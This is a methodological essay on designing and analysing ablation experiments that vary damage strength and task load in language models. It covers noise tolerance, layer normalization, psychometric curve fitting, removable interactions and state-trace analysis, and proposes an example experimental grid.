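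Models differ widely in how much absolute noise they can tolerate. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations of eight models as the models read one of two sentences, then asked an easy question, such as which sentence was about animals. The strongest noise at which a model still answered at least 95% of the questions correctly ranged from 0.004 in Mistral-Small-24B to 0.27 in Seed-OSS-36B, nearly a 70-fold difference.

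They also tested dropout, which sets each entry to zero with probability *p* and divides the remaining entries by 1 − *p* to compensate. The models tolerated dropout of 0.46 to 0.86, a much narrower range than for noise. Dropout moves a vector by about √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) times its length, so its dose scales with the vector's length. The two limits correspond to 0.9 and 2.5 times that length. Much of the 70-fold range for noise therefore probably reflects the size of the models' activations and not their robustness.

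Fornasiere and colleagues used these limits to choose 11 doses for each model, from the strongest that the model could not detect to the strongest that left easy questions unharmed. This is a sensible way to compare models, but a dose-load grid also needs stronger doses. Distinguishing a standby reserve from a shared pool requires testing whether complete removal would ruin performance on easy prompts, which can't be learned from doses that stop where those prompts begin to fail.

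### How layer normalization bends the scale

Layer normalization rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each layer receives it, so the layer's input depends on the stream's direction, not its size. If a researcher halved the whole stream, the next layer would receive the same input as before. Weakening one part of the stream changes its direction, but not always in proportion to how much that part was weakened.

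Suppose the ablated heads contribute a vector of length *a* and everything else in the stream adds up to a vector of length *b*, at right angles to it. After normalization to a length of 1, the heads' contribution has a length of

(1 − α)a / √((1 − α)²a² + b²)

If the heads contribute little compared with the rest, a dose of 0.5 cuts their contribution after normalization almost exactly in half. If their contribution is originally three times as long as the rest, the same dose lowers its normalized length only from 0.95 to 0.83. That length is still 0.60 at a dose of 0.75, then drops to zero at complete removal. The dose curve would begin nearly flat, and a researcher could mistake this for spare capacity in a shared pool even if the model had none. Normalization also enlarges everything the researcher left alone, in this case from 0.32 to 0.55 at a dose of 0.5.

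Noise has the opposite curve. In a high-dimensional space, random noise is nearly perpendicular to the signal, so normalization shrinks the signal to 1/√(1 + σ²) of its original length. This factor is 0.98 at σ = 0.2, 0.71 at σ = 1, 0.20 at σ = 5 and 0.02 at σ = 50. Raising σ from 5 to 50 therefore removes less of the signal than raising it from 0 to 1.

### A sweep of relative noise

In *NoisyCoconut*, Jerge and Evans (2026) studied a form of hidden reasoning in which a model feeds its last internal state back in as the next input instead of writing out its intermediate steps. They added noise to this state in five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and measured accuracy at relative noise levels from σ = 0 to σ = 50.

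All five curves were S-shaped. As noise increased, accuracy stayed close to normal at first, then fell steeply and levelled off near random guessing. At σ = 0.2, accuracy was still within 2–5% of its undamaged level. A sigmoid curve fitted each model's results with an R² of at least 0.94, meaning that it accounted for at least 94% of the variation in accuracy.

Jerge and Evans suggest that models undergo a phase transition, in which noise above a critical level overwhelms the reasoning. The curves are weak evidence for this because, as with Lashley's rats, an average can hide individual thresholds. Jerge and Evans also did not grade the questions by difficulty, so the curves can't distinguish a shared pool from a necessary computation without slack, though they expect the best noise level for their method to depend on task difficulty.

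Jerge and Evans use noise to make a model more reliable. The model attempts each question five times with different noise, and a vote decides the final answer. On 1,000 GSM8K problems, the voted answers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were right 76.4% of the time without noise, 78.2% at σ = 0.2 and 77.8% at σ = 0.5. Scoring only the vote would show no harm at either noise level, even though they report that individual attempts get worse at σ = 0.5. Scoring single attempts is therefore a better way to measure damage.

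### Noise in written and hidden reasoning

*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) compared this kind of hidden reasoning with written reasoning by training two versions of the smallest GPT-2. One version wrote out its steps, and the other took six hidden steps. On GSM8K, the accuracy of written reasoning stayed flat under weak noise and then fell sharply as the noise increased, while the accuracy of hidden reasoning declined steadily from very low noise levels.

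They attribute the flat stretch to how the model chooses tokens. At each written step, the model gives every possible token a score and picks the highest. Suppose "7" scores 9 and "8" scores 5. If noise changes the scores to 8.2 and 5.9, the model still writes "7", so the next step starts from the same text as it would without noise. Hidden reasoning has no such choice, so the slightly wrong vector becomes the input to the next step.

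The size of the remaining error depends on whether each step shrinks, preserves or enlarges the error it receives. If each step preserves it, the variance of the total error is proportional to the number of steps. Eight steps then produce four times the variance of two, so the error is about twice as long. If each step enlarges the incoming error by half, six steps produce up to 103 times the variance of a single step. A fixed σ at every step is therefore a larger total dose on a problem that takes more hidden steps. Zou and colleagues kept the number of steps at six, so they did not measure this effect.

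Their formula for the dose curve is

A(σ) = Φ(Δ / (√G σ))

*A* is accuracy as a fraction of its undamaged level, and Φ is the normal cumulative curve. Δ is the margin between the right token's score and that of its strongest rival. σ, an absolute dose, is the standard deviation of the noise added to each entry of the vector. *G* is the factor by which the variance of the noise grows by the time it reaches the margin. It depends on the number of steps, how much each step enlarges errors, and how differently the output layer treats the two tokens. The noise in the margin therefore has a typical size of √G σ, and the model stays right as long as this noise doesn't exceed Δ.

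With Δ = 4 and G = 4, the formula gives nearly 100% at σ = 0.5, 98% at σ = 1, 84% at σ = 2 and 69% at σ = 4. The margin is larger when the model's top token has a higher probability. At a probability of 0.99, the margin is at least ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.6, while at 0.6 it is at least 0.4. Zou and colleagues found that hidden reasoning kept the top probability between 0.2 and 0.5 in a GSM8K example.

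The formula explains the flat stretch better than the rest of the curve. It never falls below 50% because it models a single choice between two tokens, whereas a mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers. It also gives a flat start for any positive margin, so a steady decline from the beginning requires a mixture of questions, some with margins close to zero.

The comparison is also flawed because Zou and colleagues added noise to hidden reasoning at every step, but to written reasoning only at the last internal state before the output layer. The same σ therefore meant different amounts of noise, and some of the difference in results may come from where the noise entered.

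Cui and colleagues found the opposite order with a single dose of noise. They disturbed the last reasoning step before the model gave its answer, with noise over 100 times as long as the original vector.

| Model and task | Written reasoning | Hidden reasoning (Coconut) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GSM8K | 43.6 → 0.1 | 34.1 → 3.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 61.7 → 0.0 | 37.0 → 20.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ProsQA | 90.6 → 0.4 | 99.4 → 99.4 |

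The entries are percentages of correct answers before and after the noise. ProsQA is a set of logic puzzles about invented categories, and Coconut is the training method that Zou and colleagues also used. The noise was added after the model had chosen its word, so the model made no further word choice between the damage and the start of the answer. Hidden reasoning survived the noise because most of the hidden-reasoning models evidently answered directly from the question, since they did just as well on ProsQA with no hidden steps. A model may tolerate noise because it has a large margin or because it doesn't use the disturbed part.

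### The same dose can change with load

Each row of a dose-load grid is meant to have a constant dose. Keeping the ablation setting constant doesn't guarantee this, because the load can change how much damage that setting does.

Many ablations, including those in *Domain-Specific Jargon* and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning*, apply to every position in the text. Ablating ten heads this way replaces 200 outputs in a 20-token prompt and 2,000 in a 200-token prompt. When the model writes out its reasoning, it also generates more tokens for a harder problem, and the ablation acts on each of them.

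Flattened attention changes with length even at a single position. The table shows the weight a head would give the relevant token if it scored that token 8 points higher than every other token.

| Tokens in the prompt | Normal attention (T = 1) | T = 2 | Fully flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 74% | 5% |
| 200 | 94% | 22% | 0.5% |
| 2,000 | 60% | 3% | 0.05% |

Doubling the temperature removes a quarter of the relevant token's weight in the shortest prompt and more than three quarters in the 200-token prompt. A researcher who increased the number of people from 2 to 20 might conclude that the head matters more for long lists, when the head was actually damaged more. A second problem is that the relevant token loses weight in long prompts even without ablation, as the T = 1 column shows.

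A head's output can also shrink as its attention spreads over more tokens. When a head averages *n* unrelated vectors, the standard deviation of the result is about 1/√n of theirs. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) describes this effect in a one-layer, one-head model and finds that layer normalization only partly corrects it. Larger models may behave differently, especially if their heads stay focused on a few tokens.

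Because of this shrinkage, some kinds of dose fall as load rises, while others grow. If attention spreads evenly and the variation of a single token has a length of 1, the prompt-specific part of the output has a length of 0.25 with 16 tokens and 0.0625 with 256. Replacing the output with its average moves it by that length, so the dose falls with load. Absolute noise with a length of 0.05 is 20% of the prompt-specific part in the short prompt and 80% in the long one, so the dose rises.

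One remedy is to measure the dose at every load. The researcher records the internal state just after the ablated part, with and without the ablation, and computes the relative change:

measured dose = average of ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖

If α = 0.5 produces a change of 0.10 with 2 people and 0.20 with 10, the researcher can lower α for the longer list until the changes match, or plot accuracy against the measured change instead of α. Changes of equal size are not always equally harmful, because the task may use the direction of one but not the other. Matching can also remove a real effect. If heads write more strongly because they have more names to keep apart, ablating them should cause a larger change at high load, and this may be the effect a shared pool would produce. It is therefore safer to report results both at equal α and at equal measured change.

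A researcher can also fix the number of ablated positions, such as only the last token or only the words of the pair in question. Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed a single sentence and varied its length from 3 to 23 tokens. The models' ability to tell which sentence had been disturbed levelled off after 15 tokens, which suggests that each extra position strengthened the disturbance up to that point. However, a fixed number of positions is a smaller share of a long prompt, and the model may find the same information at positions that were not ablated. Padding every prompt to the same length avoids both problems, though it makes the easy prompts longer.

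### Separate dials for load

Changing the load raises a similar problem, because a harder task usually differs from an easier one in several ways. In *CogniLoad*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025) built a set of logic puzzles with three settings that can be adjusted separately. Each puzzle introduces several people and their attributes, such as the colour of their socks and the music they last heard. A series of statements then changes the attributes, for example by having everyone in green socks listen to electronic music. The final question is about one attribute of one person.

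The difficulty setting, which can be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10, controls how many people and attributes there are and how complicated each statement can be. The length setting is the number of statements, which can be 20, 50, 100 or 250. The distractor setting is the share of statements that affect the person in question, with seven values from 5% to 95%. The other statements change other people's attributes and have the same form, so a model can't skip them as easily as it could skip unrelated text. Kaiser and colleagues tested 22 models on all 140 combinations.

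The models were not ablated, so the results show only how undamaged models respond to load. Length had the strongest effect. With 250 statements, only gpt-5 (76%) and o3 (68%) answered more than half of the puzzles correctly. Twelve of the 22 models fell below 50% by difficulty 5. Distractors had a less obvious effect, because many models did worst when 25–50% of the statements were relevant and better at both extremes. Adding distractors therefore does not always make the task harder, which matters when the number of distractors is used as a measure of load.

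Kaiser and colleagues also found that 17 of the 22 models did worse on puzzles that were both long and difficult than the separate effects of length and difficulty predicted. GPT-5 and o3 showed no detectable compounding of the two effects. In most models, then, an ablation experiment that raises length and difficulty together could not show which of them made the damage worse.

The dials are useful for such an experiment, but they are not completely independent. If the share of relevant statements stays fixed, a longer puzzle also contains more relevant updates. To lengthen the text alone, a researcher can compare a 20-statement puzzle that is 50% relevant with a 100-statement puzzle that is 10% relevant, since both contain 10 relevant updates. Raising the difficulty dial from 1 to 10 also lowers the success rate of random guessing from 33% to 9%, because each attribute then has 11 possible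 values instead of 3. The researcher therefore has to recalculate the critical dose at each setting.

Some failures at high load came from the token limit and had little to do with reasoning. With 250 statements, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out of its 32,000-token allowance in 268 of 350 puzzles. In an ablation experiment, damage that only made a model's output longer could cause the same failure, which would look like a loss of capacity on long problems.

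### Adding a second task

Researchers can also raise the load by adding a second task and leaving the original one unchanged. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, inserted sums between the words of a sentence, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =". The model had to solve the sums and then answer a question about the sentence, such as whether the bartender blended the cocktail. There were ten types of sums, with two or three numbers of 1, 3, 5, 10 or 30 digits each.

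The sums also clutter the text, so Emura and Sugawara included a condition in which the model saw the sums but had to ignore them. They compared plausible sentences with implausible ones, such as one in which the cocktail blends the bartender, to see whether solving sums would make a model rely more on what usually happens than on grammar. For GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, solving the sums lowered accuracy on implausible sentences more than ignoring the sums did in four of the six sentence types. These models made the most errors on implausible sentences when given 30-digit sums. The other four models generally lost as much accuracy when they ignored the sums as when they solved them, so the clutter was enough to explain their loss.

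No one ablated these models, but the design would suit a dose-load grid because the sums get longer while the sentence and the question stay the same. At each length, a researcher could measure how much an ablation hurts comprehension when the model solves the sums and when it ignores them. The text is identical in both conditions, so prompt length could not explain a difference between them. If the harm grew with the length of the sums only when the model solved them, this would suggest that arithmetic and comprehension use the same part of the model.

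Emura and Sugawara discarded trials in which the model got the sums wrong, to make sure that it had not skipped them. This step would need to change in an ablation study, because a model would probably get more sums wrong under stronger ablation. Discarding those trials would leave mostly the ones in which the damage had little effect, so the harm to comprehension would look smaller than it was.

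## How are the curves fitted, and when does an interaction mean anything?

Each cell of a finished dose-load grid holds a count, such as 156 right answers from 200 prompts with 10 people at a dose of 0.5. To find out which of the four models fits, a researcher corrects the counts for guessing, fits a curve at each load and compares the critical doses. An interaction means that the damage does more harm on hard prompts than on easy ones. Testing for one is not enough to replace these steps, because whether an interaction exists can depend on how the researcher measures harm.

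### Correcting for guesses

A model that guesses when it doesn't know the answer scores higher than the share of answers it knows. If guesses succeed at a rate *g*, that share is

corrected accuracy = (A − g)/(1 − g)

After correcting for guessing, an accuracy of 0.60 becomes only 0.20 with 2 options, because half of all guesses succeed, but 0.56 with 10 options. A model that scored 0.60 on both list lengths would be doing much better on the long lists.

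*Fitting the psychometric function*, which covers such curves in human perception, sets *g* to 1 divided by the number of options. A damaged language model may also guess words that aren't among the options. If only half of its guesses are names from the prompt, the floor with 10 people is 5% instead of 10%. One remedy is to compare the model's scores for the listed names alone and count the highest as its answer. The researcher also has to shuffle the names, in case the damaged model always picks the first.

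### Fitting a curve at each load

At each load, the researcher fits

accuracy = g + (1 − g − λ) × F(α)

where F falls from about 1 to about 0 as the dose rises. The lapse rate, λ, covers errors that occur at any dose, including none. Two common choices for F are

logistic: F(α) = 1/(1 + e^(b(α − m)))

Hill: F(α) = 1/(1 + (α/m)^h)

In both the logistic and Hill forms, *m* is the dose at which F is one half. If the curve falls all the way to chance, *m* is the critical dose. The steepness is *b* in the logistic form and *h* in the Hill form, which pharmacologists took from a 1910 paper on haemoglobin. A steep curve means most prompts fail at nearly the same dose.

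The two forms differ at the ends of the dose range. With m = 0.2 and b = 10, the logistic curve is already down to 0.88 at zero dose, so it implies a loss before any damage. The Hill curve always starts at exactly 1 but may not reach zero at complete removal. With m = 0.8 and h = 4, it is still 0.29 at α = 1. Fitting both forms shows how much the critical dose depends on the choice of form.

A computer fits the curve by maximum likelihood, which means it searches for the values that make the observed counts most probable. If 78 of 100 answers are right, a curve that predicts 80% accuracy makes this count about 4.5 times as probable as one that predicts 70% does.

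This method is very sensitive to stray errors where the curve predicts almost none. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, give an example from a visual detection task with six blocks of about 50 trials. With λ fixed at zero, the fitted slope drops from 1.045 to 0.560 when the observer blinks and gets one easy trial wrong. The slope barely changes if λ can vary.

Letting the lapse rate λ vary in the fit does not always remove bias. Prins could not reproduce Wichmann and Hill's finding that it removes nearly all of it, and found systematic errors in both thresholds and slopes. Palamedes Toolbox, a guide to curve-fitting software, attributes the problem to the fact that curves with quite different lapse rates can fit the same data about equally well. Researchers can only estimate λ reliably by testing where the curve is flat. This is difficult in perception experiments,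 where even the easiest stimulus may be slightly hard, but an ablation experiment has an exact zero dose, so extra prompts with no ablation give a direct estimate of λ.

Wichmann and Hill limited λ to 6% and treated higher values as a sign that the experiment had gone wrong. That limit would be too low here because an undamaged language model may fail 40% of the hardest prompts. λ therefore needs its own value at each load.

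### When the curve has no usable midpoint

Some dose curves level off well above chance. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tested 11 strengths of an intervention on one direction in the model Chameleon-7B, with 250 prompts per strength on each of two tasks. Accuracy on a navigation task fell by 24.8 percentage points by strength α = 0.6, and by at most 5 more points at higher strengths. Accuracy on a logical expressions task rose. The tasks are of different types, so they don't form a load scale, but both curves would be hard to fit with a standard curve.

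For a curve that levels off, Mechanistic Validity, a website on standards for research into model internals, recommends a Hill equation with a separate maximum effect:

loss = E × α^h/(α^h + m^h)

Here *E* is the largest share of above-chance accuracy that the ablation can remove, and *m* is the dose that removes half of *E*. This means *m* is no longer the critical dose, which is the dose at which the model loses half of its above-chance accuracy. With *E* = 0.6, *m* = 0.4 and *h* = 4, the critical dose is 0.6. If *E* is below 0.5, the model never loses half, and the critical dose is recorded as "none up to complete removal". A standby reserve would produce such entries at low load.

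A curve that reverses direction is worse, because a fitting program will still return a midpoint, which can be misleading. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) studied steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, and asked whether a model needs the same dose when working as an agent as it does in a chat. In one model, the agent's response rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30 and collapsed to about zero at 43. The fit put the agent's midpoint 20.4 units above the chat midpoint, but the points where the raw curves crossed one half put the agent's midpoint 3.6 units below. Pinto excluded this case from the main results.

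If accuracy goes from 98% to 3% between two neighbouring doses, the data can't determine the slope, but the researcher can report the critical dose as a range between those doses. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports the size of flaw that a model will reject in this way. For one set of problems, it puts Claude Fable 5.1's threshold between 0.03% and 0.1%, the tested sizes on either side of it.

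### How the critical dose changes with load

When plotted against load, the critical dose should stay constant for a necessary computation without slack, fall along the line 1 − k/C for a shared pool, and exist only at high loads for a standby reserve. Serial errors also make it fall, along a curve whose shape depends on how the dose affects each step.

The pool model predicts the line's slope and also its starting point, which should be a dose of 1 at a load of zero. Suppose the critical doses are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 at 2, 5 and 8 people. These points lie on a straight line, but the line reaches only 0.67 at a load of zero. A pool of 30 units would still fit these doses if each person used one unit and the task used another 10 regardless of the number of people.

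Loads without a critical dose must stay in the analysis. If a researcher drops the 2-person and 5-person prompts because their curves never reach the halfway point, they remove the evidence for a reserve, and the remaining loads may look like an ordinary pool.

Each critical dose also needs a margin of error, which using the same prompts at every dose can reduce. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% between two doses. If each dose is tested on a different set of 200 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 3.5 percentage points. If both are tested on the same 200 prompts, and 22 answers change from right to wrong while 2 change from wrong to right, the standard error is 2.3 points.

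To keep this advantage when estimating the critical dose, the researcher draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps each prompt's results at all doses together, refits the curves and repeats this thousands of times. Pinto did so 10,000 times for each model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the midpoint was 4.84 in chat and 5.85 as an agent, a difference of 1.01 with a 95% interval from 0.78 to 1.27. A comparison at one dose would have been far less informative, because the ratio of the agent's response to the chat response ranged from 0.07 to 1.11 depending on the dose.

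### Five points against fifteen

Suppose an ablation lowers accuracy from 0.95 to 0.90 at low load and from 0.75 to 0.60 at high load. The table shows four measures of the harm. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, ln(A/(1 − A)), where A is accuracy. The last row uses the serial-error model's measure, the fall in ln(A) per step, and assumes that the low-load task has 2 steps and the high-load task has 8.

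| Measure of harm | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 5 | 15 |
| Fall in log-odds | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Factor by which errors increased | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Added risk per step | 0.027 | 0.028 |

Accuracy fell three times as many percentage points on the hard task as on the easy one. In log-odds the two drops are nearly equal, and errors increased by a larger factor on the easy task. The serial-error model fits well without any interaction.

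Even the log-odds result depends on the chance correction. If every question had two options, the corrected accuracies would fall from 0.90 to 0.80 and from 0.50 to 0.20. The log-odds would then fall by 0.81 and 1.39, and the interaction would reappear.

Researchers often test for an interaction with a linear model, which assumes that equal steps in ablation strength or task load cause equal changes in accuracy. Domingue et al. (2022) found severe bias and many false interactions when they applied linear models to right-or-wrong outcomes. According to *Interacting With Curves*, the false positive rate can reach 100% in realistic situations where the true effects are curved. Testing more prompts doesn't help, because the error comes from fitting straight lines to curved effects.

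### Which interactions survive a change of scale

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained the general problem with an imaginary memory experiment. Recall is worse after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop is larger in one condition than in the other. This doesn't show that people forget faster in that condition, because the experimenter measures the probability of a right answer rather than the quality of the memory, and nobody knows the exact relation between them. Loftus drew four possible relations. Better memory gives more right answers in all four, but two preserved the interaction, one removed it and one reversed it.

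Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) give an everyday example in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*. On a 100-kilometre drive, going 10 kilometres per hour faster saves 30 minutes at a starting speed of 40, but only about 14 minutes at 60. Whether the two changes are equal depends on whether they are measured in speed or travel time.

An interaction is removable if some rescaling that keeps the order of the results would make it disappear. A crossover is not removable, because no such rescaling can turn an improvement into a loss. In a dose-load grid, a crossover would mean that an ablation helps at one load and hurts at another, or that a damaged model does better on 10 people than on 2 while the intact model does worse.

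Wagenmakers and colleagues classify a third group of interactions as borderline, where one factor has no effect at one level of the other but some effect at another level. This is the pattern researchers would most like to see for a standby reserve. No rescaling can remove it in principle, but establishing it requires evidence that the effect at low load is really zero, and a test near perfect accuracy provides little such evidence. If 200 easy prompts produce no new errors, the true rate of new errors could still be as high as 1.5%.

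Few psychologists seem to have absorbed Loftus's point. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 significant interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classed only 4 as nonremovable. They also showed example results to 100 people, mostly psychology students and staff, and only 4 recognised the removable interaction.

A grid with at least three doses and three loads allows a subtler test called double cancellation. The table puts one of Loftus's numerical examples into a dose-load grid.

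| Dose | Hard | Medium | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Middle | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| High | 10% | 35% | 40% |

At the middle dose and medium load, accuracy is 50%. Lowering the dose one level raises it to 70%, while making the task one level easier raises it only to 65%. At the high dose and hard load, accuracy is 10%, and the same two changes raise it to 45% and 35%. In both cases, lowering the dose raises accuracy more than reducing the load. If dose and load add up on some scale, then lowering the dose two levels from the high-dose, hard-load cell must also raise accuracy more than reducing the load two levels. It does, giving 50% rather than 40%. If accuracy at the high dose and easy load had been 55% instead of 40%, no rescaling of accuracy could have removed the interaction.

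Random error can cause such failures too. *The monotonic linear model* (2026) offers a statistical test of whether an interaction is removable.

For the four models, however, this whole approach has a limit. With the effects of guessing removed, every one of them predicts a removable interaction:

- In the shared pool and the standby reserve, the inverse of Φ turns accuracy into a dose term plus a load term.
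- In the necessary computation, the logarithm of accuracy is ln A₀(k) + ln f(α).
- In the serial-error model, ln(−ln accuracy) is ln k + ln(−ln q(α)).

A nonremovable interaction would count against all four models. If the interaction is removable, that alone doesn't show which model is right, so the researcher has to compare the scale on which each model predicts the interaction will disappear and the accuracy values each predicts.

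### Floors, ceilings and finer measures

Researchers often report scores as percentages of the original score to make easy and hard tasks comparable. Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, where they skipped up to eight layers in several models. They warn that these percentages mislead when the original accuracy is near the floor, for example at 0.10 or below, so they also report the absolute accuracies. If a model solves 8 of 100 problems before the ablation and 12 after it, its score is 150% of the original, though the difference is probably noise.

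Correct guesses cause a similar error at higher scores. On two-option questions, a model that falls from 60% to 50% keeps 83% of its score, but it now does no better than guessing.

Ahmad and colleagues kept only the prompts that the intact model got right, which can also exaggerate the harm on hard tasks. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 hard prompts correctly, and a harmless disturbance turns 6 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right. Accuracy on all 100 prompts is still 60%, but on the 60 selected prompts it has dropped from 100% to 90%. On an easy task where no answer is close to flipping, the same disturbance would change nothing.

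When accuracy is near its maximum, it can fail to reflect harm from an ablation. Suppose the right token's score, or logit, is 4 above that of its only rival, and an ablation cuts this gap to 2. The probability of the right token falls from 98% to 88%, but accuracy doesn't change because the right token is still the top answer.

Ahmad and colleagues measured such a gap in their true-or-false task. They replaced one neuron's value in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the value it takes for the opposite statement. The gap, summed over a true and a false statement, fell from 7.78 to 3.67. The right verdict still scored higher on average, so an accuracy test could have missed much of the damage.

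The gap can also help show whether heads that a researcher can remove without harm on easy prompts are idle there or belong to a pool. Removing them should leave the gap unchanged if they are idle, and will probably shrink it if they contribute to a pool. Mechanistic Validity notes that the same head can look essential on one measure and redundant on another, so a researcher should report accuracy as well as the gap.

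For tasks with two kinds of case, such as the matches and non-matches in Gong's letter-memory experiment, d′ does a similar job:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* is the inverse of Φ, a hit is a match that the model reports, and a false alarm is a non-match that it reports as a match. A fall from 99.5% to 98% correct on both matches and non-matches lowers d′ from 5.2 to 4.1, about the same loss as a fall from 84% to 69%. But with 200 matches and 200 non-matches, 99.5% correct means only one error on each, so estimates of d′ near 100% accuracy are very uncertain.

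d′ also separates sensitivity from bias. Suppose a model starts with 90% hits and 10% false alarms, and after an ablation it reports matches more readily, with 97% hits and 27% false alarms. If half of the cases are matches, accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, while d′ hardly moves, from 2.56 to 2.49.

### Plotting one load against another

State-trace analysis avoids having to choose a scale by plotting performance on one task against performance on another. In a dose-load grid, the horizontal axis could be accuracy with 2 people and the vertical axis accuracy with 10 people. Each dose gives one point, and the points form a curve as the dose rises. The researcher then adds a second curve for matched random damage.

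If random and targeted damage give the same curve, the chosen heads have no special connection with long lists, because a random ablation that lowers the 2-person score as much as the targeted one also lowers the 10-person score as much. If random damage gives scores of 97% with 2 people and 78% with 10, while targeted damage gives 97% and 30%, then a single quantity such as "total damage" can't explain both results. Rescaling either axis can't merge the two curves, because it bends both in the same way.

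*State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool* (Dunn, Kalish and Newell, 2014) argues that state-trace analysis supersedes inferences from interactions. However, the method needs good data. *The dimensionality of perceptual category learning* (Newell, Dunn and Kalish, 2010) reanalysed an experiment in which people learned categories under a memory load. The plot seemed to show two separate processes, but three modified replications found only one resource. In simulations in *Designing state-trace experiments to assess the number of latent psychological variables* (Hawkins, Prince and colleagues, 2023), a version of the method for two-way choices performed well with larger samples.

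Two curves do not prove two mechanisms. Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, trained a small neural network at two learning rates and plotted its progress on two sequence-learning tasks. The points fell on two curves, although only the learning rate differed. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, conclude that state-trace analysis can count how many parameters vary but not how many systems there are. They also show that a single curve can't reveal whether damage affects one task and spares the other. If a model had a standby reserve, damage would affect performance at high load and spare it at low load, so state-trace analysis can't confirm or rule out a reserve.

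### Choosing among the four models

The most direct approach is to fit each model's equation to the whole grid at once, including the guessing rate. After the chance correction, the model of a necessary computation without slack predicts that changing the load rescales the dose curve vertically, while the shared-pool model predicts that it shifts the curve sideways. Pinto tested which of these changes better described the difference between chat and agent settings. The sideways shift fitted better in all five cases, but in three of them the curve also changed shape. The choice of S-shaped function changed the estimated size of the shift by up to threefold but didn't change its direction. The direction in which a critical dose moves is therefore more reliable than the dose's exact value.

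The pool model is a special case of the reserve model, with nothing left over after complete removal (B = 0), so the reserve model always fits the same data at least as well. A fair comparison therefore uses data that the models were not fitted to. The researcher can fit the models to four fifths of the prompts, calculate the probability each model assigns to the results on the remaining fifth, and repeat with a different fifth each time until every prompt has been held out.

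Leaving out whole rows or columns is a harder test. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to three doses and then predicted two doses in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model family. They point out that another smooth curve might have done as well, since the new doses lay between the old ones. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tested predictions beyond the fitted range. It chose between a logistic curve and a straight line across 14 models, then refitted each curve without its most capable model and predicted that model's result. The equivalent here would be to predict results at the highest load from results at the other loads.

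Before running the experiment, the researcher should check that results from the planned grid would be enough to distinguish the four models. To do this, the researcher can simulate results from each model, fit all four models to every simulated grid, and count how often the model that generated the data comes out best.

Testing at a harder load can help far more than adding prompts when two explanations fit the same data. The serial-error model predicts 90% at 2 steps and 66% at 8, but a pool with a wide spread could give the same figures. At 5 steps, the serial-error model predicts 77% and the wide-spread pool 80%, and it would take about 1,400 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 16 steps, the predictions are 44% and 23%, and fewer than 50 prompts would be enough.

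### A grid that would be enough

The following design is an illustration, not a standard. It assumes a task like the list of people and foods, with single-token answers.

| Setting | Levels |
|---|---|
| Dose α | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| Load *k* | 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16 people |
| Prompts | 200 per load, the same ones at every dose |
| What to ablate | the chosen heads, and 5 random sets of the same number |

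Seven doses match the number Mechanistic Validity prefers, and Pinto required at least five, with doses on both sides of the midpoint. The design needs 1,200 runs without damage and 43,200 with it. The standard error of each accuracy is at most 3.5 percentage points. Running the undamaged model on another 800 prompts at each load would add only 4,800 runs and cut the standard error of a 5% lapse rate from 1.5 to 0.7 percentage points.

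The researcher should choose the loads from a pilot test of the undamaged model. If its corrected accuracy is already below 50% with 12 people, an ablation has little accuracy left to remove, and loads of 3, 5 and 7 people would be more useful than 12 and 16. The researcher may also need to test a second round of doses. In a pool with room for 10 people, the critical dose at 2 people is 0.8, which falls in the widest gap between doses in the table, so the researcher would add doses of 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 at the lowest loads.

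## What happens when the model must keep more items apart?

Among experiments on the number of items a model has to keep apart, Gong's letter-memory study comes closest to a grid of ablation strengths and task loads. Gong measured 15 undamaged models at six loads and intervened on them at three of those loads. The loads are finely graded, but Gong tested most of the interventions at only one strength.

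### A stream of letters

Psychologists call the task the N-back test and use it to measure working memory in people. Each sequence has 24 letters, and the model judges whether each letter matches the one *N* places back. With N = 2, the last letter of "t, k, t" is a match, but the last letter of "r, t, k, r" is not, because the earlier r is three places back. Gong calls this kind of repeat a lure and includes four in every test sequence.

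The whole stream stays in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to store anything. The prompt is equally long at every *N*, so changing the load doesn't change the context length. Gong also showed the models the correct answers for all earlier letters, so that one mistake could not cause the next.

The models came from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families and had 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so they were much weaker than the best models of 2026. Their median d′ was 2.57 at N = 1, then fell to 1.93, 1.40, 0.91, 0.73 and 0.52 as N rose from 2 to 6. For a model with no bias toward either answer, 2.57 corresponds to 90% correct and 0.52 to 60%. The median did not drop suddenly at any load. Lures caused most of the difficulty. At N = 2, the median model reported a match for 79% of lures one place away from the right position, but for only 4% of other non-matches.

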